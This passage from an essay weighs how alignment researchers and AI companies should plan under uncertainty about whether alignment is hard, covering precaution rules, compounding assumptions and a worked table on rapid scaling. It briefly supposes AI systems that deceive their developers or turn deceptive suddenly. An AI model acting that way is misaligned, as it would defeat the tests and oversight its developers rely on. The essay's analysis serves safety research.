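The result also depends on the project being useful if alignment is hard. If her project would achieve nothing in the hard case, she should design it for the easy case. An Anthropic researcher, answering questions online about the company's plans, used similar reasoning to explain why much of its research was aimed at relatively optimistic scenarios. The researcher thought that work on those might, for example, raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%, and that progress would be much harder in the pessimistic scenarios, where the first task is to recognise the danger.

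### Assuming that the danger may be real

In 2023, Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it should always act on the assumption that it may be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario, unless it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. Its reason was that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

The rule is weaker than it sounds, because the company has to assume only that it *may* be in such a scenario, which anyone with a credence of 0.05 in the pessimistic scenario already believes. In practice, the rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to relax precautions, which makes sense when the possible loss is much larger than what the precaution sacrifices. If a precaution sacrifices 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 100 units in the pessimistic scenario, it is worth taking whenever the credence in that scenario is above 1%.

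The main weakness is that "sufficient evidence" is undefined. If the worst faults appear only in very powerful systems, good behaviour by weaker ones may never be sufficient, and the company would have to keep every precaution indefinitely. A company under commercial pressure might instead decide too soon that it has enough evidence. To prevent both, the company would have to specify in advance which results would change its mind.

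Worley (2018) proposes a more general rule in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's.) When people have to make an assumption and can't reliably judge how likely it is to be true, Worley recommends choosing the one that minimises false positives, where people think an alignment method will work and it doesn't. A false negative, rejecting a method that would have worked, delays the benefits of AI, but a false positive could be catastrophic.

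One of Worley's examples concerns whether moral facts exist. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. An AI system could satisfy both by giving Alice the cake and Bob the pie. But suppose its designers assumed that moral facts exist, and the system wrongly takes the Golden Rule ("do unto others as you would have them do unto you") to be one. It might reason that Alice wants others to go without cake, so she should go without it too, and likewise for Bob and pie. Both would then be worse off. Worley concludes that designers should not assume either way, because a system that remains open to both possibilities can correct itself.

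The rule favours assuming that alignment is hard, since people would then reject more methods that don't work. But they could avoid false positives altogether by rejecting every method. Worley prefers false negatives only if all else is equal, and it may not be. Suppose a careful developer's method has a 60% chance of working, and a competitor will use one with a 30% chance if the careful developer waits. Waiting then lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Experiments and audits also provide some evidence about how hard alignment is, so there is less need to choose an assumption without regard to its probability.

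### Planning for the cases where one can still win

A more hopeful approach is to plan for the cases in which effort could still make a difference. The essay *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game, known as her "outs", and plan for drawing one of them, because she will probably lose if she only tries to limit her losses. Suppose one of the 20 cards left in her deck would win, but only if she attacks now, and she will certainly lose if she defends. She should attack, even though she has a 95% chance of losing.

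A reader objected that Magic players know their outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI could go well, so a desperate plan might ruin some of them. A plan that adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival isn't worth trying if it removes 3 points from chances nobody has noticed. Another reader expected that a hundred people following the advice separately would often undermine one another. These objections are strong against drastic plans but weaker against looking for new alignment methods, which is the kind of work the essay is mostly about.

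The essay was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2022 that humanity had almost no chance of solving alignment. Yudkowsky imagined someone with an unpromising scheme who argues that everybody will die if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. He warned that people who reason this way rarely stop at one improbable assumption. They assume away the next unwelcome fact for the same reason, and end up planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one. He thought people could make better use of unexpected good luck if they kept planning for the world they believed they were in.

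This criticism can also apply to assuming that alignment is hard, although that assumption is hardly comforting in itself. The researcher also makes the comforting assumption that her project would add 10 points in the hard case, and this influences her decision more than anything else in the calculation.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and people have to start work on one of them before they know whether the others will. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends such work as long as people don't pretend the whole plan is likely to succeed. The essay also raises the concern that constant criticism discourages people from making plans at all, and mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered.

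### How an assumption can become a belief

People may find it hard to work from an assumption for years without coming to believe it. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler suggested that they temporarily assumed the hypothesis and then judged how well it fitted the evidence, and that any task that leads people to do this is enough to raise their confidence. Tešić and Hahn also wrote in a later paper that research consistently shows that an explanation for an event increases confidence in it.

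An alignment researcher may spend every working day explaining how a system could deceive its developers. If the effect found in these experiments carries over to her work, her credence that alignment is hard could rise from 0.2 to 0.4 without any new evidence. The experiments don't show that the effect keeps growing over a career. If she worked from the assumption that alignment is easy, her credence that it is hard could fall instead.

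People who work from an assumption they don't believe can fail by starting to believe it, but they can also fail by forgetting to act on it. According to Soter, accepting something you don't believe takes effort, because you have to notice when your real belief is affecting your reasoning and keep it from doing so, much as you might hide your anger from a colleague. This probably becomes harder over longer periods and in more settings. A tired or distracted researcher who believes alignment is easy may go back to relying on that belief and skip a check that only the hard case would require.

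Limiting the assumption to a specific task should help with both problems. The researcher could write "this test must work even if the system is trying to deceive us" into the project's design, so she doesn't have to remember it each time. She could also record her credence before starting and later ask herself what evidence justifies any change.

### Too many assumptions

Yudkowsky's warning about repeated assumptions is easy to put into numbers. If five independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all of them are true is

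0.5^5 = 0.03.

Suppose a project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but only if every assumption it depends on is true. Suppose also that each assumption independently has a 50% chance of being true. With one assumption, the project's expected gain is 5 points. With five, it is about 0.3 points, and a project that adds 1 point in every case would be better.

The joint probability of several assumptions falls less if they tend to be true together. If the first of five assumptions has a probability of 0.5, and each of the others has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones are true, the probability of all five is about 20%. But people can easily overlook this decline if they add assumptions one at a time over several years, because each seems reasonable on its own. Worley recommends reducing the number of assumptions in an alignment plan, especially unstated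 ones.

A plan that needs five lucky breaks may still be the best one available. To find out, people have to multiply the probabilities of those breaks and compare the result with the chances that their other options would succeed.

### Actions that could help or harm

The researcher could design her project for the hard case without much risk because she expected it to help in the easy case too. She could be wrong about this, since work on an inadequate technique can hide a system's faults. A working assumption isn't enough for actions that help in one case and do harm in the other.

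Rapid scaling, or quickly building larger and more capable models, is an important example. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Critics replied that rapid scaling might be acceptable if alignment is easy, but would be very risky if it is nearly impossible or if deception appears suddenly.

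Suppose rapid scaling raises the chance of a good outcome by 4 percentage points if alignment is easy, perhaps by giving researchers better evidence, and lowers it by 10 percentage points if alignment is hard.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Expected effect of rapid scaling |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.6 points |
| 0.2 | +1.2 points |
| 0.3 | −0.2 points |
| 0.4 | −1.6 points |

Someone who assumes that alignment is easy will always favour rapid scaling, and someone who assumes that it is hard will always oppose it. Both ignore the credence that should decide whether to scale rapidly. Anthropic's rule doesn't decide this either, because in every row of the table alignment *may* be hard.

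Using different assumptions for different decisions makes this worse. A company could design its tests for the hard case and then defend rapid scaling by pointing to the easy one. One critic complained that Anthropic took such a wide range of scenarios seriously that it could always find one in which scaling was a good idea. Bratman's view allows people to accept different claims in different contexts, but a decision about scaling affects what happens in both the hard and easy cases, so the company should weigh them in the same calculation. The company also needs to keep its credences from drifting in the way Koehler's review suggests, since in this example a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would reverse the decision.
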